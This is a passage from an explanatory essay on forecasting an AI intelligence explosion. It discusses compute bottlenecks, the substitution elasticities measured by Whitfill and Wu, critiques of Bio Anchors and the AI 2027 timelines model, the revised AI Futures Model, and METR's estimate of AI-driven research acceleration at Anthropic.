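| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

A ceiling on research speed eventually stops the acceleration, because ideas keep getting harder to find while research can't get any faster. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that when σ is below 1, growth can explode only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then cause an explosion by themselves, which seems unlikely. So if σ is below 1, no realistic r could sustain an explosion forever, though progress could still speed up a great deal first.

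When σ is exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but λ/β has to be multiplied by labour's weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight in research is also a third, Ho and Whitfill's estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.6.

Forethought's model sets σ to 1 and gives labour a weight of one half. If in the past compute for experiments grew at least as fast as the number of researchers, that weight implies cutting r from 4 to 2 or less when compute stops growing. Forethought cut it only to 3, partly because the number of experiments as large as the leading models hasn't grown. With the larger cut, its median r would end at about 0.8.

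Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Epoch's argument that σ is probably below 1. Epoch admits that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, but notes that inputs in other parts of the economy often limit each other. In American manufacturing, for example, σ between labour and capital is about 0.7. Epoch concludes that a similar value for AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency improved tenfold.

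Davidson replies that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. Those studies cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. And AI researchers could get more from the same chips by running smaller experiments or stopping bad ones early, which has no obvious counterpart in manufacturing.

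These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't supply a better one. Davidson bases his own range for ρ, from −0.2 to 0, largely on an intuition about the model's output: he finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress by less than 10 or perhaps 30 times. He thinks differences within this range matter little in the early stages, but in the table they change the effect of 900 times the labour by a factor of three. Overall, he gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone raises effective training compute by five orders of magnitude in under a year.

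### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how research compute per employee changed as employees became more expensive relative to compute. If companies use much more compute per employee when compute gets relatively cheaper, compute and employees are substitutes.

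Their first specification uses raw compute and gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute replace each other easily. The second instead counts how many experiments near the size of the largest training runs a company could afford, and gives a σ of −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

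The answers differ because the price of compute and the price of a large experiment moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if it could replace labour. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment near that size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't replace large experiments with more staff.

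Neither result is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year. The second specification therefore has nearly the same numbers on both sides of the regression, which may push σ towards 0 whatever its true value. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first result is sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. In one of their checks, a different method lowers σ to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold.

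Randomised experiments would be more convincing, and Whitfill and Wu plan to run some. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI labour to reduce the cost. To tell the two specifications apart, the experiments would also have to vary the size of the models that teams try to improve. The second specification is closer to the truth if improving a model ten times as large takes ten times as much experimental compute, and the first is closer if teams can learn what they need from small models.

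### The time each round takes

Even with good values for both quantities, the equation could be wrong. In Chan and colleagues' example, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 19 months. The date of this vertical asymptote affects how sudden the modelled explosion looks, even though hardly anyone expects software to become infinitely good.

Ord shows that the asymptote comes partly from the choice of equation. When the growth of A depends on a fixed power of A, any growth faster than exponential takes A to infinity in finite time. If Ȧ instead equals A × log(A), growth is still faster than exponential, but A never reaches infinity. This could happen if each AI researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the number of researchers.

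Ord's stronger point is that improvement happens in rounds. Developers have to build a better AI before it can help build the next one. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds only a finite amount. An asymptote therefore requires the length of the rounds to shrink towards zero, and quickly. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to two years, but rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to more than any number of years, so they produce no asymptote.

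Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. By the time progress in their example is ten times as fast, software doubles about every two weeks, so a three-month round would have to produce six or seven doublings. Improvements that don't require a new training run could make the rounds shorter, but probably not arbitrarily short. Ord doesn't rule out an explosion. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and Forethought's main conclusion still held in a version of its model that includes time for retraining.

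### What remains unmeasured

Most of the missing data are inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how fast algorithms improve there, how companies divide their research spending among people, data and different uses of compute, and how much AI contributes to the research. They found no data on spending for the compute used to run AI researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues still attempt a rough calculation, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI models on a common scale. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a period in which its models gained 16 points. That works out at about 9% a point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They conclude that AI progress is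 not yet sustaining its own acceleration, although the gain per point seems to be rising.

This conclusion depends on their assumption that r is 1. If r is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models, the threshold falls to about 8%, so 9% is enough.

The models were useful even though they couldn't supply the values of these two quantities. Davidson's 2023 ranking had already placed the returns to software research and the strength of the bottleneck among the inputs with the largest effects. It was clear without a model that ideas run out and experiments need chips, but the equations add the thresholds and show that high returns to research can't sustain an explosion if compute is a hard bottleneck. That gave researchers something specific to measure, and led to Whitfill and Wu's study and Tadepalli's ranking of uncertainties. But the best available estimates fall on both sides of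 the thresholds, so the chance of an explosion that a modeller reports still depends mostly on the ranges they choose.

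## Whether the numbers are false precision

A modeller who is unsure of an input can give it a wide range, but that doesn't help if the input describes a way of building AI that nobody ends up using. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, made this objection to the Bio Anchors forecast in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Davidson took his training requirement for AGI from that forecast.

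### Yudkowsky's argument and Karnofsky's reply

Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors estimates how much computation it would take to train a neural network comparable to a human brain, then asks when a developer could afford it. Her median was about 2050. Yudkowsky's argument against it goes roughly like this:

1. The date of AGI depends on how much computing power exists, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge.
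2. Forecasters can extrapolate the first of these from a graph, but they know almost nothing about the other two.
3. The brain doesn't fill the gap, because AI will use computation in a very different way.
4. Researchers keep looking for cheaper methods, so if AGI is decades away, they will probably build it by a method nobody has invented yet.
5. So an estimate anchored on the brain says very little about the date, however wide its range.

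To support the third premise, Yudkowsky points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He also cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction that supercomputers would match the brain's computing power by about 2010, and that human-level AI would follow. Supercomputers reached Moravec's figure in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow.

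Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the necessary compute every two to three years. Yudkowsky thought a steady rate couldn't represent the effect of new methods, and he checked it against the past. At that rate, algorithms would have become only about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers using 2006 methods could then have reproduced any 2021 AI result with 50 times the computing power, which he found hard to believe.

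Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that Bio Anchors is meant to bound the date of AGI, not pinpoint it. Cotra estimates when one expensive route to AGI becomes affordable. By then, somebody will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one, so the estimate is a soft upper limit. On this reading, the fourth premise is no objection, because an unforeseen method would only make AGI arrive sooner.

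But the expensive route has to work, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He expected a scaled-up GPT model to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that a design fairly close to GPT's would probably be enough, given decades of refinement.

The reply also makes Bio Anchors less informative than its median suggests. Cotra treated 2050 as a rough central estimate because she thought other considerations might offset the chance of a cheaper route. Karnofsky's median was about 2060, and he knew people who had read the same analysis and expected AGI within 15 years. This spread answers Yudkowsky's suspicion that the method was bound to produce a respectable-sounding "30 years", but it also means that much of each forecast came from the reader's own judgment.

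### What carries over to takeoff models

Davidson's model and GATE both assume that better algorithms only reduce a fixed compute requirement, so Yudkowsky's first, second and fourth premises apply to them too. Karnofsky's defence helps them less, because the length of a takeoff is the difference between two dates, and an upper limit on each date doesn't limit the difference. A new method might shorten takeoff by making the last tasks much easier for AI while barely helping with the first 20%, or it might equally do the reverse and lengthen it.

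The objection to using the brain as an anchor matters less here. Assuming that AGI is far easier to train shortened Davidson's median takeoff by only about a year, and brain sizes were only part of his evidence for the effective FLOP gap.

Davidson presents his model as putting numbers on Yudkowsky's own essay "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", which is about how much an AI gains by reinvesting its abilities in better AI. Both accept the basic idea that this feedback matters, but Yudkowsky is much more doubtful that anyone can use it to predict dates.

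### How Bio Anchors turned out

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that Cotra got most of the difficult parts right. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more compute, and effective compute has remained a workable measure of that progress. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. No new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has replaced deep learning. Even the strange range of anchors did little harm, because keeping only the most plausible ones barely changes the estimate.

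Cotra's median was still about twenty years too late judged by the forecasts of 2026, most of which ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Alexander attributes the error mainly to Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, and the figure from Epoch's later data is 200%.

She had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main component. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She then lowered the rate, partly because she expected progress on a narrow benchmark to be faster than progress towards AGI. The study's rate was already too low, and her judgement moved the estimate further from the truth.

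Yudkowsky's test on the past had given reason to doubt the same number. He took the implausible result as a reason to reject the method, but it could also have been a reason to raise the rate.

Davidson adopted the 2.5-year doubling time for software, so his model contains the same error. Alexander draws on a 2025 review of the model by John Crox, who compared its inputs with Epoch's data. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Covering the 12 orders of magnitude between the largest training run of 2022 and Davidson's requirement for AGI takes about 22 years at the slower rate and under 12 at the faster one. With Epoch's numbers, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 instead of 2043.

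Takeoff should also be faster. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it crosses Davidson's gap of 4 orders of magnitude in just under four years with no extra help from AI, about half as long as in his simple calculation. That estimate is probably too short, because spending can't keep growing this fast forever. But if software has improved much faster than he assumed, the returns to research may also be higher than he assumed, unless research effort grew faster too.

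This result reflects fairly well on the equations but badly on the stated uncertainty. Correcting one input moves the answer most of the way to current forecasts, yet Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. A sensitivity test can't show how much an input matters if that input is held fixed, and Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, had warned that Cotra entered some core variables, including algorithmic progress, as single values instead of ranges.

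The test is also incomplete. Current forecasts are not outcomes, and until somebody builds AGI, nobody can check how much compute it takes.

### A curve that sets its own date

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. It came with several technical appendices and reached a very large audience. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique. It focuses on the timelines model, which forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, and does not address the separate takeoff model.

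The simpler version of the timelines model extrapolates a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that it completes with a given reliability, here 80%. The model starts in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes that doubles in 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

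4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after ten times as long as the first doubling takes, whatever the starting horizon is. As with the growth equations Ord examined, the infinity comes from the form of the curve. One reader changed the starting horizon in the code to 15 nanoseconds, and the most common arrival date was still mid-2026.

The 10% comes from the model's documentation, but the caption of a graph published with the story gave 15%, which is an important difference. The table applies the formula to the two forecasters' targets for a superhuman coder, tasks of 1.5 months and ten years, at 167 working hours a month. The table leaves out the extra speed that the model adds for AI's help with research.

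| Time each doubling takes | Months to 1.5-month tasks | Months to ten-year tasks | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4.5 months | 45 | 73 | never |
| 10% less than the last | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% less than the last | 24 | 28 | 30 |

The second target is 80 times as long as the first. The forecasters' disagreement about the target changes the forecast by more than two years with steady doublings, but by only about four months with the 15% curve, where it hardly matters.

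titotal accepts that a curve with an infinity in it can be a reasonable approximation over a short period. The complaint is that the forecasters had little evidence for this one and, in the original version, treated the 10% as certain. Their best argument is that long tasks may not need many skills that medium ones don't, so that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks could be easier than going from one day to ten. That supports some kind of acceleration eventually, but not a constant 10% from 2025 onwards.

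The critique also found mismatches between the text and the code. The forecasters' preferred version of the model begins by predicting when AI will reach top human scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. The documentation fits a curve to past scores, but the simulation instead uses dates the forecasters chose. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table did list the chosen dates. A widely shared graph of "AI 2027's prediction" didn't come from the model. When titotal ran the model's assumed research speed-up backwards, the result was that progress had become more than 50% faster since 2022, while one of the forecasters put AI's contribution at 3 to 30%.

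The most general problem is that METR's data had only 11 points. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, and both fitted about equally well. By 2030, one reaches an infinite time horizon and the other reaches a horizon of a few months. Six curves, each defensible with plausible-sounding arguments, put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. titotal endorsed none of them, and they aren't equally likely. But the data aren't enough to choose between them, so the choice has to rest on arguments about AI.

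### Is a bad model better than none?

Eli Lifland, who built much of the timelines model, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo admitted several mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that the graph misrepresented the model and dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve. They still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. At first they said the critique wouldn't change their median much, but Lifland later said it might.

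Their main defence was that the model was the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let others see and correct their reasoning. The first point doesn't show that the model is good enough to rely on. The second is convincing, since titotal could find the mismatches only because the code was public, and nobody can audit an intuition that way.

Other readers argued that people have to make decisions anyway. Someone choosing a career in AI policy has to act on some view of how soon AGI will come, and carrying on as before is also a bet. titotal advised making plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The objection is that such plans may not exist. The best preparation for AGI in three years differs from the best preparation for AGI in thirty, so even a cautious planner needs rough odds.

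This shows that people need estimates, but not that they need simulations. Critics of the model gave examples of formal work doing harm. The economist Paul Samuelson repeatedly forecast that Soviet output would overtake American output. "Growth in a Time of Debt", a 2010 economics paper, helped politicians justify austerity in Europe before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. In both cases the numbers probably had more influence than an openly stated hunch would have had. Yudkowsky had the same worry about Bio Anchors. He thought its many alternative calculations and admissions of uncertainty would mostly make readers trust it more.

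Another defence was that the modellers already held the worldview behind *AI 2027* and used the timelines model to check that the worldview didn't require a wild break from existing trends. This is probably closer to what happened, but the check is weak, because a modeller with so many free parameters and a choice of curves could make almost any date pass.

### What changed in the next version

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) changed its makers' opinions, so it did more than repeat them. The model, which the AI Futures Project released that December, puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did. The group attributes more of this difference to better modelling than to new evidence about AI. Kokotajlo, one of the makers, still had an intuition that favoured earlier dates, but he mostly went with the model.

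With Lifland's median settings, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moves from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one, if both use a superexponential curve. Slower growth in computing power and staff accounts for about one year of the delay, the limited supply of compute for experiments for another, and new parameter estimates for a third year. The remaining two years come from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. The old model left out the tendency of software ideas to get harder to find, and a bug made it overstate how much early AI systems help.

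Diminishing returns to research were already central to Davidson's model in 2023, so leaving them out was an avoidable mistake. The mistake also shows why the equations are useful, because the forecasters didn't see a consequence of their assumption until they wrote it down properly.

Takeoff is also slower in the new version. In the old one, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took about 70% as long as the one before. The new one focuses on "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. At the median settings, if only research taste improves, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. Growing compute supplies can still speed up takeoff, so these figures don't rule out a fast one.

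The model's forecasts still depend heavily on judgment. AI Futures Project says only some of the parameter values are grounded in data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Switching from the superexponential curve to a plain exponential delays Kokotajlo's date for automated coding by five years, to 2034. The model gives a 43% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within three years, but Lifland raises this to 60%, largely because the model omits automation of chip research and the wider economy.

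### A measurement from inside a company

Until recently, modelers had little direct evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research. In late 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

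The main measurement, a benchmark index, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

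Outsiders can't fully check whether the numbers are false precision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The estimate supports the claim that AI speeds up the development of better AI before it can do all the work itself. Davidson's tradeoff between a shorter takeoff and a later AGI depends on that claim, as does every model in which early automation shortens takeoff. If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.8 times as fast, which is a large effect for systems that still work alongside human researchers.

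METR's estimate doesn't show that the acceleration will sustain itself. Adding a lot of AI labour speeds up research for a while whether the returns to research are above or below 1. To tell these cases apart, METR would have to repeat the measurement and see whether the pace keeps rising without ever-larger additions of chips and staff. The estimate also doesn't measure the effective FLOP gap, because an index of well-specified tasks doesn't show how much harder the last, messier tasks will be to automate.
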